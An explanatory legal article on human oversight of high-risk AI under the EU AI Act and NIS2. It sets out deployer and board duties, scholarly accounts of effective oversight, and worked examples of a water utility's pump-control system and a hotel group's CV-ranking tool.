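# Human oversight duties for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act and NIS2: competence, authority and timing

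## The two laws, whom they bind and from when

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices and places most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to protect a water network. One requirement is human oversight, which means that an organisation using a high-risk system must put it in the charge of people who can monitor, overrule and stop it. NIS2, the EU's second directive on the security of network and information systems, requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water to manage the risks to the computer systems they depend on, and it makes their boards accountable for that work. The two laws overlap when an organisation covered by NIS2 uses AI to run part of a critical service.

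The two laws differ in legal form. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, binds organisations directly, and the same text applies in every member state. A system that is high-risk in one country is high-risk in all of them, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm. NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, requires member states to pass their own laws. The EU's Court of Justice has held since the 1980s that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so a privately owned water supplier's NIS2 duties come from a national statute. That statute may go further than the directive, which sets only a minimum.

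### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The AI Act places its duties mainly on providers and deployers. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as an employer, a bank or a water company. Private individuals using AI for personal purposes are not deployers. A company that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

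A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, this happens when it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that uses a general chatbot to score job applications, when the chatbot's maker has clearly ruled out recruitment, has changed its purpose and takes on the provider's duties.

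Whether a system is high-risk also depends on the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission warns in the general part of its draft guidelines that a line in the terms of service is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk class if the rest of the material promotes a high-risk use.

There are two high-risk classes. Annex III of the Act contains the first, a closed list of uses in eight areas:

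- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits, including credit scoring
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and elections

The second class comes from Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws. An AI system belongs to it if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and if the product must also pass a third-party conformity assessment, a check by someone other than the manufacturer. Medical devices and lifts are typical examples. The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and trains. Machinery moved into Section B in July 2026.

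Annex III has an exit. A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a later human assessment. The exit is closed to any system that profiles people, that is, processes personal data automatically in order to evaluate them. Nor can a provider leave the class merely by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission is firm on this point in the draft: human involvement does not change what a system is for, and oversight is something the Act demands of high-risk systems, not a way out of being one. (It can help to show that the system's task really is preparatory, but no more than that.)

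### Essential and important entities

Whether NIS2 applies to an organisation depends first on its sector. Annex I of the directive lists sectors of high criticality, including energy, transport, banking, health, drinking water, waste water and digital infrastructure. Annex II adds others, such as postal services, waste management, chemicals, food production and parts of manufacturing. As a rule, the directive covers an organisation in these sectors if it is at least medium-sized, which means it has 50 or more staff, or a turnover and a balance sheet total both above €10 million.

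An essential entity is usually a large organisation in an Annex I sector, meaning one with at least 250 staff, or with turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet total above €43 million. Some organisations are essential at any size, including providers of domain name services and every organisation that a member state has identified as a "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2557, or CER Directive). Most other organisations covered by NIS2 are important entities. Both have the same basic security duties, but the authorities supervise essential entities more closely.

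The directive places certain duties on each entity's "management body" but does not define the term. In practice it means the board or its equivalent, and national company law determines who that is. Banks fall within a NIS2 sector, but for risk management and incident reporting they follow DORA, a separate regulation on digital resilience in finance, instead of NIS2.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

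The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed those rules. The legislators gave the late arrival of technical standards as one of their reasons.

The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through a product under Annex I. The postponement covers the oversight articles and the rest of Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the design requirements for providers and the duties of deployers. As of December 2026, deployers therefore do not yet have a legal duty to assign an overseer, the natural person in charge of watching a high-risk system. Since February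 2025, however, organisations that use any AI system have had a weaker duty to attend to their staff's "AI literacy". The July amendment softened this into a duty to support the development of that literacy, without guaranteeing any individual's level. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the amendment did not change the stricter competence rule for deployers of high-risk systems.

The amended Article 111(2), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market or in service before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption extends to "operators", a term that includes deployers. The relevant date is the first sale of the model, not the purchase of the individual copy. In the recitals, the explanatory part of the amending regulation, the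 European Parliament and Council of the EU explain that if one unit was lawfully on the market in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same.

An employer that buys a recruitment system in 2029 would have no oversight duty under the Act if the system first went on sale in the EU in October 2027 and its design has not changed since. If the system was instead launched in January 2028, the employer would have all the oversight duties. A buyer therefore needs to know the date of first sale and the history of design changes, which only the provider is likely to have.

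The meaning of a "significant" change is not entirely clear. Recital 177 of the AI Act equates it in substance with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A system from before the cut-off may never have had such an assessment, so there may be no record against which to judge whether a change was foreseen. For software that its maker retrains or updates every few months, the exemption could end soon or last for years, depending on how authorities interpret these terms.

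The exemption is temporary for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. Guidance from before July 2026 may be out of date on these points. The Commission's draft guidelines, for example, give the postponed dates of application but still show 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems.

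### How far NIS2 has got

NIS2 is further along, but progress varies by country. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law, and most missed the deadline. The Commission opened infringement proceedings against 23 of the 27 in November 2024, and in May 2025 it sent 19 of them a reasoned opinion, the last formal step before it can go to court. Germany was one of the 19. Its rules have applied since 6 December 2025, according to *Cybersecurity*, an article by Hessel and Schneider for the German technology site heise. An organisation that operates in several countries has to check the position in each.

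The directive is also under revision. On 20 January 2026 the Commission presented a package that McDermott Will & Schulte's *New EU cybersecurity package* (2026) describes as a revision of the Cybersecurity Act with targeted amendments to NIS2. The NIS2 amendments aim to simplify implementation, according to the European Parliament's file, *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*. Progress has been slow, and the legislative tracker BILL's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* lists the NIS2 proposal at first reading in the Parliament, with its last recorded activity on 9 June 2026. On the Cybersecurity Act proposal, Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), citing Politico, reported at the end of November that member states had dropped a mechanism for designating non-EU countries as a cyber risk, though Chinese suppliers such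 as Huawei could still face restrictions.

A third proposal, the wider Digital Omnibus, is separate from that package and would change the rules for reporting cyber incidents. It also covers data protection, and it is different from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and will next negotiate with the Parliament. Until one of these proposals becomes law, the 2022 text of NIS2 and the national statutes based on it still apply.

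### Where the laws meet

The AI Act and NIS2 overlap mainly in point 2 of Annex III to the AI Act. It makes an AI system high-risk if it is intended to be used as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether a system falls under this point therefore depends largely on what counts as a "safety component".

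Recital 55 of the AI Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or people's health and safety, but are not necessary for it to function. One example is a system that monitors water pressure. The recital excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, and the European Commission's draft guidelines apply this exclusion to decoy systems that lure attackers and to tools that detect unauthorised access. An AI tool used only to protect a water company's network from intruders is therefore outside the AI Act's high-risk class, even though such protection is central to NIS2 and the tool's failure could let someone shut off the supply.

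The July 2026 amendment tightened the definition. A component now fulfils a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience do not qualify. But the new Article 6(1b) still includes any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. Software that schedules pumps for the hours when electricity is cheap is therefore hard to classify. Its purpose is to save money, which suggests it is excluded, but Article 6(1b) suggests it is included if a wrong command from it could burst a main. The Commission's draft dates from May and does not reflect the new wording. It does list systems that adjust how infrastructure behaves to limit physical harm among the safety functions, and it advises considering whether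 an independent backup would prevent the harm anyway.

The draft also states the Commission's view that point 2 applies only where the user is a critical entity that a member state has identified under the CER Directive. This is a narrow reading, because the AI Act borrows only that directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which depends on whether an asset is necessary for an essential service and does not mention whether anyone has identified its owner. The reading also fits awkwardly with a class that depends on the provider's intentions, since a provider may not know which of its customers are critical entities, and that status can be confidential. The Commission answers that providers may choose to build to the high-risk standard anyway, and that a critical entity can demand compliance in its contracts without giving its reasons.

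Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. A water company that no member state has identified as critical can cite the draft for now, but relying on it alone would be unwise.

If the Commission is right, both laws would bind every deployer in the critical infrastructure class, because every critical entity under the CER Directive is automatically an essential entity under NIS2. But a medium-sized water supplier can fall under NIS2 without being a critical entity, and its pressure-control system would then not be high-risk.

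Because the AI Act classifies systems and NIS2 classifies organisations, all four combinations occur.

| | Organisation under NIS2 | Organisation outside NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk AI system** | A water company's system that controls pumps and keeps pressure within safe limits | A hotel group's system that ranks job applicants |
| **AI system that is not high-risk** | A water company's tool that detects intruders on its computer network | A hotel group's tool that forecasts room bookings |

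The same software can fall under the AI Act alone or under both laws, depending on who uses it. If the water company bought the hotel group's ranking system for its own recruitment, the system would still be high-risk under the AI Act, and the company would also have to secure it under NIS2 as one of its information systems.

### Two cases

Two invented organisations, taken from the top row of the table, will serve as examples from here on.

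The water company supplies drinking water to a city of 400,000 people and has 600 employees. Its government has identified it as a critical entity, which makes it an essential entity under NIS2. In the spring of 2028 it puts into service a newly launched AI system from an outside provider. The system reads pressure and flow sensors across the network and sets pump speeds and valves by itself. The provider sells it as a way to prevent pressure surges, which burst mains, and pressure drops, which can draw contaminated water into the pipes. Relief valves protect only some of the mains. Control room operators work in shifts around the clock and can run the pumps by hand. One operator on each shift is the overseer.

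The employer is the hotel group, which has 2,000 staff. Hotels are not a NIS2 sector, so only the AI Act applies, whatever the group's size. Early in 2028 it too starts using a newly launched system, which reads applications and ranks the candidates for each vacancy. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI, and because the system profiles applicants, it cannot use the exemption open to some Annex III systems. The overseer is the recruiter who goes through the ranked list and decides whom to invite. Most applicants near the bottom of the list will never be told why they were not invited.

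## What counts as human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act does not define human oversight. Its meaning has to come from Article 14, which sets design requirements for providers, and Article 26, which requires deployers to assign people to carry it out.

### What the provider must build

Article 14(1) requires a provider to design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that natural persons can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the article, but the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as of 27 July 2026, is the same as in the original Act. "Natural persons" means human beings, so a second AI system that checks the first can help an overseer but cannot replace one.

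Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. Checking a system only for commercial reasons does not serve this purpose. If the hotel group's recruiter reviews the ranked list only to find the strongest candidates, nobody is checking for unfair treatment of applicants, which is the main reason the Act classes recruitment software as high-risk.

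Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider may build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It must settle on these measures before the system goes on sale or into service. In the water company's system, a fixed limit on how fast the software may change a pump's speed would be a built-in measure, and a rule that an operator must always be at the control desk would be a measure for the deployer.

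Recital 73 gives some idea of what the legislators had in mind. The text, which a law firm reproduces in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, mentions built-in limits that the system itself cannot override, a system that responds to its operator, and mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. (A recital helps to interpret the Act but creates no duties of its own.)

Paragraph 4 lists five things the provider must enable the overseer to do. One concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. The table applies all five to the two example cases.

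| Ability under Article 14(4) | Operator at the water company | Recruiter at the hotel group |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Knows which sensor failures mislead the system | Knows which kinds of CV the system scores badly |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Does not treat a quiet screen as proof that pressure is normal | Does not treat a high score as proof of merit |
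| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Can tell a planned pressure change from a mistaken one | Knows whether the score measures suitability or only similarity to past hires |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or override an output, in any particular situation | Sets a pump speed by hand | Invites a candidate ranked 200th |
| (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it in a safe state | Halts the system and runs the pumps by hand | Switches the ranking off and reads applications in order of arrival |

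The provider owes these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a system may comply without offering all five in full. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also finds the list uneven and says Article 14(4) looks like a loose collection of items that seemed useful during the negotiations. The stop button is a concrete requirement, while "properly understand" is vague. The paper adds that the list covers the system's output but not its input. For example, a recruiter may understand what a score means without knowing that the software failed to read the second page of a CV.

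Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which is recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73 justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match. It also limits the burden on deployers. The two people may work for different organisations, one may be the system's operator, and automatic records of both checks in the system's logs can be enough.

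The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so much of the rule's practical value depends on what national legislators decide.

### What the deployer must staff

Article 14 binds the provider, who is usually not present when something goes wrong. Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation using the system. Paragraph 1 requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system in line with its instructions. Paragraph 2 requires them to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Paragraph 3 preserves their freedom to organise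 their own resources and activities when carrying out the oversight measures indicated by the provider.

The Act does not specify how many overseers a system needs, how senior they must be, whether they may do other work at the same time or how many cases one person may handle in an hour. It also does not require overseers to be employees. The deployer has some choice between checking every output and checking the system's overall behaviour. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, illustrates the second approach with a system that decides on pay rises. The overseer only makes sure that the results stay within a set level of parity and does not examine individual decisions. This can reveal patterns that nobody would find by reviewing one case at a time. However, if it is the only form of oversight, it is harder to reconcile with Article 14(4)(d), under which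 the overseer should be able to override the output "in any particular situation".

The freedom covers only how the deployer carries out the provider's measures, so the deployer cannot drop any of them. If the instructions for the pump system require an operator at the desk at all times, the water company can choose its shift pattern, but it cannot leave the desk empty at night to save money. The people it assigns must still have all four attributes in paragraph 2. Paragraph 3 also does not affect the deployer's duties under other laws, which for the water company include the national rules that implement NIS2.

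### When the instructions are too thin

Much of this depends on the provider's instructions, which under Article 13 must describe the oversight measures. If the ranking system's only oversight instruction is that a qualified member of staff should review the results, the provider has very likely broken Articles 13 and 14, because it has not identified anything specific for a deployer to do. The hotel group's position is less clear.

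Thin instructions from the provider probably do not limit the recruiter's duty to carrying out the few measures they contain. Article 26(3) mentions measures "indicated by the provider", but that phrase describes the deployer's freedom to organise its work. The duty to assign competent people comes from paragraph 2, which contains no such condition, and Article 26 has no exception for deployers whose provider has told them too little. Thin instructions therefore make paragraph 1 easy to satisfy but paragraph 2 difficult, since the recruiter needs knowledge that only the provider may have, such as which kinds of application the system tends to misjudge.

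The hotel group would have to close the gap itself. This is easiest before it signs the contract, when it can ask the provider in writing what the scores mean, which faults are known and what happens when someone switches the system off. After that, it can test the system on old applications whose outcome it knows and add its own checks around the software. It should be careful about altering the software, because a substantial modification would make the group a provider under Article 25.

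If the group cannot learn what an overseer needs to know from either the provider or its own tests, it has nobody competent to assign and cannot lawfully use the system. This follows from the Act's wording, but no court has ruled on it, and none is likely to before the duties begin in December 2027. A deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed.

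### Oversight and the human in the loop

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that human oversight is causally different from having "a human in the loop", meaning a person who is a necessary step in each decision. Many organisations describe their safeguard as a human in the loop, and lawyers and engineers often treat the term as another name for oversight.

Baum and Laux classify a person's role by whether the process would still produce a decision without that person. If it would not, the role is constitutive, and they compare the person to a gate because nothing gets through until the person acts. If it would, but the person could have prevented, changed or overridden the decision, the role is corrective. They call this person a human on the loop and compare them to a switch.

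A well-known scale of automation levels from 2000 illustrates the break between requiring a human's approval and allowing a human veto. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to object and then goes ahead. The human's role changes completely between these levels, although the scale treats the change as one more small step. If the operator falls asleep, the level 5 system does nothing, while the level 6 system acts when the time runs out.

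Baum and Laux treat oversight as a demanding form of the corrective role. An overseer must be systematically prepared and able to monitor the system consciously and intervene where necessary, so that the risks from the AI fall substantially. A clerk who has to approve every decision and clicks "approve" without reading is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. An operator who watches the pumps all night may be overseeing them very well even if he never intervenes. Baum and Laux expressly address this kind of restraint, noting that it changes no output but that the operator would have responded to a faulty one.

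Baum and Laux also distinguish three ways of correcting a system, based on when a person acts. The person can watch and step in in real time, review the system's work afterwards to change its future behaviour, or set limits in advance. A driver cannot correct a car's emergency braking while it happens, for example, but somebody can adjust the sensitivity that triggers it. A slow review can still count as real time. If a reviewer checks a day's decisions in one batch before any of them takes effect, Baum and Laux class this with live monitoring, because the correction can still change the decision itself.

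The water company's operator fits the corrective role, since the system sets pump speeds whether or not anyone is watching. The recruiter is a mixed case. No invitation goes out unless the recruiter sends it, but if the recruiter reads only the top of the list, the ranking alone determines what happens to everyone further down. For those applicants, the recruiter has at most an unused power to intervene. Baum and Laux acknowledge that the classification depends on where one draws the boundaries of the decision process, and here the choice matters a great deal to the applicants at the bottom of the list.

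One person may hold both roles, but Baum and Laux warn that someone who runs a process tends to lose the distance needed to oversee it. Sterz and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring. A personnel manager must invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness, but the only remedy for unfairness may be to invite people who look less suitable on paper. Baum and Laux suggest two ways to reduce the conflict when nobody else can do the real-time job. The organisation can have a second, independent person review the overall pattern of decisions, or design the system to flag where the first person's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

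As an account of the AI Act's own vocabulary the distinction does not fit perfectly. The two-person check in Article 14(5) makes both people necessary steps, because the deployer may do nothing until they confirm the match. By the test above they are in the loop, and yet recital 73 calls the check an "enhanced human oversight requirement". Baum and Laux say that they are not trying to define the Act's terms, so this is no refutation, but it does mean that a deployer cannot treat their taxonomy as the legal definition. Its use is more modest. It shows that an organisation which has put a person into every decision has not thereby shown that anyone oversees the system. (The data protection rule on decisions "based solely on automated processing", in Article 22 of the GDPR, is a separate test.)

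Having a human in the loop does not take a system out of the high-risk class under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as summarised by the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). In the recruitment examples the blog lists from the draft, tools that match or rank candidates are high-risk, while software that extracts data from CVs or schedules interviews can use the exemption for minor tasks. An employer cannot gain much by splitting a ranking tool into such parts, because the Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences the decision about a person.

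This view is not final. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) gave 23 June 2026 as the closing date for the consultation on the draft, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page later listed 23 July, with formal adoption to follow. As of early December 2026, no adopted version appears to be out. Jones Day, a law firm, expects the guidelines to become a benchmark for the national authorities that enforce the Act. The final version seems unlikely to reverse this view, because any provider that met Article 14's oversight requirement would then escape the high-risk class.

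### Does "effective" oversight have to work?

Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". This can be read to require only that oversight is possible, or that it actually reduces the risk.

Much of the wording supports the first reading. The provider must design a system that people "can" oversee, and must deliver it so that overseers are "enabled" to do five things. Oversight must "aim" to prevent or minimise risk, which it can do without succeeding. The overseer must "remain aware" of automation bias, but the text does not require them to resist it successfully. Article 26(2) likewise lists what an overseer must have but sets no result for them to achieve. A practical argument also supports this reading, since the provider does not employ the overseer and cannot guarantee what that person will do when busy.

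The second reading starts from the word "effectively", which would add nothing if a manual and a stop button were always enough. Paragraph 2 supplies the standard for effectiveness, which is the reduction of risk. Sterz and colleagues read the article this way. In their view, paragraph 1 requires measures capable of achieving their purpose, and so sets a minimum level of effectiveness for every system. Recital 73 is also worded more strongly than the article, since the provider's measures should, where appropriate, "guarantee" that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority.

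The readings are closer than they look. Whether people can oversee a system effectively is a question of fact. If trained recruiters working at a normal pace miss most of the faults in a ranking, people cannot effectively oversee the system, whatever controls the interface provides. But a single missed fault proves little, because the law aims to minimise risk rather than eliminate it. The most convincing interpretation is therefore that the law requires overseers to be able to oversee the system effectively in their actual working conditions. Article 14(3) supports this by tying the measures to the "context of use".

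How an organisation interprets the oversight requirement affects what evidence it should collect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two methods. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has had training and that there is a stop button. Or researchers can observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override accurately. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation can pass it without any effective oversight. Observation tests whether oversight is effective, but it requires expertise and money, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody knows how often to repeat it. When overseers are meant to catch unfair outputs, people also disagree about which outputs are unfair. Langer and colleagues suggest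 combining the two methods, with an empirical study where the checklist leaves doubt.

Technical standards may eventually settle some of this. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has published for the purpose, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. But as of 21 October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published, according to the European Parliament's research service, and the rest were still in development. Sterz and colleagues add that a standard can provide only a presumption, so in a dispute a court would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective.

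### What makes an overseer effective

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions, all of which an overseer has to meet.

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work, or an objection that management ignores as a matter of course, does not count.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it.
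- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a hopelessly dull task may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risks, and gives reasonable weight to other people's interests in doing so.

They argue that the first three conditions make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An organisation that blames an overseer who lacked one of them is blaming the wrong person. They find most of their conditions in the Act. Understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access, and the abilities to override and stop correspond to causal power and self-control. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in the Act, which regulates actions rather than motives. An employer can still influence motives through the design of the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the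 four conditions, recommends making the work motivating and satisfying, though designers cannot rule out that an overseer has bad intentions or conflicting interests.

The scheme's weakness is that it has no threshold. Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness is a matter of degree but do not say how much a given system needs, which a deployer or a court would want to know.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) instead defines oversight by its results, assessing it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The paper describes three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder because the overseer has to notice an inadequate output that the system presents as normal. The most demanding is synergy, in which the overseer corrects the bad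 outputs and leaves the good ones unchanged, so that human and machine together do better than either would alone.

Gaube and colleagues also break oversight into preconditions. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires that the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that some intervention is feasible at that moment. These preconditions are more useful for finding a fault than a general question about effectiveness, because an organisation can check them in order and find which one fails.

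Melanie Fink, an associate professor of European law at Leiden University, uses three markers to interpret Article 14: the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The university's *Human in the loop* (2026), which summarises Fink's chapter in a commentary on the Act, also cites a related podcast's warning about officials who are formally responsible for AI-assisted decisions but lack the time or understanding to influence them. Fink calls this setting the human up for failure.

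Fink is also more selective than the others about what overseers should do. People are not very good at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but they are better at giving an affected person a hearing, which software cannot properly do. So an organisation should decide in advance what it wants from its overseer and choose a task that people can perform well. It should also keep its other safeguards, because in Fink's view a good outcome should never depend on the overseer alone.

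### Both readings applied to the ranking system

Suppose 400 people apply for a job as a hotel receptionist. The system ranks them all, and the recruiter opens the first 30 applications and invites six people. Nobody at the hotel group knows that the system gives low scores to applicants with a gap of more than a year in their CV, many of whom are mothers returning to work.

If the law requires only that oversight be possible, the hotel group probably complies. Its recruiter has been trained, including on automation bias, and follows the provider's instructions. The recruiter can also open any of the 400 applications, invite the applicant ranked 200th or switch the ranking off.

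If oversight has to work, the group fails, because the fault affects applications that the recruiter never opens, and the 30 on the screen look good. The recruiter could read every application, but at five minutes each this would take more than 33 hours for one vacancy, and the software would have no purpose. Reading a few more might not help much, because the fault is a pattern across hundreds of cases and each low score may look defensible by itself.

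The theories identify nearly the same problem. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the recruiter has causal power but lacks epistemic access. The recruiter's intentions may also not fit the oversight role if the employer rewards filling vacancies quickly. For Gaube and colleagues, the first link in the chain fails because the relevant information is not available to the person who is supposed to act on it. Fink also considers giving people a hearing, which the others do not. A recruiter might handle a rejected applicant's complaint well, but applicants who never learn why they were not invited have little basis for a complaint.

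The arrangement also fails on the intermediate reading, which requires a real capability under normal working conditions, because the recruiter has the power to correct the fault but no realistic chance of discovering it. The provider is responsible for part of the remedy. It could design the system to show why an application received a low score and to compare the scores of different groups, such as applicants with and without career gaps.

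The rest is up to the hotel group. It could have a second person review the overall pattern every month, but it would have to specify who acts on what, because Gaube and colleagues found in their own hiring example that two official overseers may each leave the problem to the other. A monthly comparison finds only the patterns somebody thought to compare. To find others, the recruiter could read a random sample of the applications below the cutoff. It would be best to hide the scores at first, because people who have already seen a system's verdict tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it, as Sterz and colleagues explain.

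The sample need not be large. If 18 of the 370 unopened applications have wrongly low scores, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 64% of the time. Over three similar vacancies, the chance rises to about 95%. Reading each sample would take the recruiter less than two hours at the same speed, which does not seem disproportionate. The recruiter would still have to recognise the low score as a mistake.

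## What NIS2 requires of management and staff

NIS2 contains no rule on human oversight of AI, but its duties cover the network and information systems that an organisation uses to run its operations or provide its services, and these often include AI. The software that sets the water company's pump speeds is part of such a system, along with the sensors, the servers and the data links between them. The company must therefore manage the risks to that software under NIS2 whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk.

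Two articles contain most of what matters here. Article 20 concerns the board, and Article 21 concerns the measures the organisation must take.

### What the board must do

Article 20(1) of NIS2 requires the management body to approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how the organisation carries them out. Member states must also ensure that the management body can be held liable if the organisation infringes Article 21. Article 20(1) does not specify what form that liability takes or who can enforce it, and it leaves in place any national liability rules for public institutions, public servants and officials. The directors of a city-owned waterworks may therefore face different consequences from the directors of a private supplier, although their duties are the same.

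The duty to approve the measures cannot reasonably require directors to write the control room's procedures. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which sets detailed rules for certain digital companies, shows one way to divide the work. The board approves the main security policy and reviews it at least once a year, while lower levels of management approve policies on particular topics, such as access to systems. At least one person reports directly to the board on security. The board, or someone who is accountable and has the authority to manage risks, must also accept any risk that remains after the company has taken its measures.

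If the water company followed this model, the board or an accountable manager would have to accept, on the record, the risk of leaving one operator alone with the pump software at night. The engineers who bought the software could not make that decision on their own.

Article 20(2) requires board members to follow training so that they can identify risks and assess the organisation's security practices and how those practices affect its services. It does not specify a syllabus, a number of hours or an exam. A director of the water company should be able to ask what happens to the water pressure if the pump software fails overnight, and to recognise a poor answer, but need not know how the software calculates a pump speed.

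### The minimum measures and who has detailed rules

Article 21(1) requires organisations to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage the risks to their systems and limit the effect of incidents on the people they serve. Whether a measure is proportionate depends on the organisation's size and exposure to risk, the likelihood and severity of incidents, the state of the art and the cost.

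Article 21(2) lists ten areas that the measures must cover at a minimum. Six of them most affect who runs an AI system and how: incident handling, business continuity, supply chain security, checks on whether the measures work, training, and staff security with access control. The other four are risk analysis, secure purchasing and development, encryption, and secure login and communications.

The measures must follow an "all-hazards approach". The hazards in Recital 79 include theft, fire, flood, power failure, system failures and human error. NIS2 therefore covers a frozen sensor or a mistyped setting as well as an attack by a hacker. *Evaluating Organization Security* (Seeba, Valgre and Matulevičius, 2025) objects that for engineers security is always relative and that covering all hazards is unattainable. The directive requires a level of security appropriate to the risks, not complete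 protection. But the objection has some force, because a company cannot tell from the text when it has done enough.

The Implementing Regulation is more specific, but it binds only a limited group:

- providers of domain name services and registries of top-level domains
- cloud, data centre and content delivery providers
- managed service providers and managed security service providers
- online marketplaces, search engines and social networks
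- trust service providers, which issue such things as electronic signatures

NIS2 covers 18 critical sectors, but only the digital ones have these further rules at EU level, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The other sectors, including water, depend on national law, although the Commission can adopt similar rules for them.

In ENISA's *Technical Implementation Guidance*, Moulinos and Theocharidou (2025) give non-binding advice on applying the regulation. They expect the advice to be useful to organisations outside the regulation too. The water company can use both documents as a model, but failing to follow them is not in itself a breach. However, if the AI provider also operates or maintains the software for its customers, it may count as a managed service provider and have to follow the regulation.

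### Applying the measures to an AI system

The European Commission requires companies covered by the regulation to assign competent employees to detect and respond to incidents, and to make sure that alarms lead to a timely and qualified response. Companies must also give employees, suppliers and customers a simple way to report suspicious events. The response has three stages: containing the incident, removing its cause and, where necessary, recovering from it. Companies must test these procedures at planned intervals.

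Suppose a pressure sensor at the water company sticks at a slightly low reading, and the software keeps speeding up the pumps to raise the pressure. The operator may not know whether the cause is a broken sensor, a weakness in the AI model or an intruder. Under an all-hazards procedure, the operator can halt the software to contain the incident without first knowing the cause, which specialists can look for afterwards. The control room and the IT security team need to agree in advance on who does what, because a security analyst who suspects an intruder may want to cut the network connection that the operator needs to run the pumps by hand.

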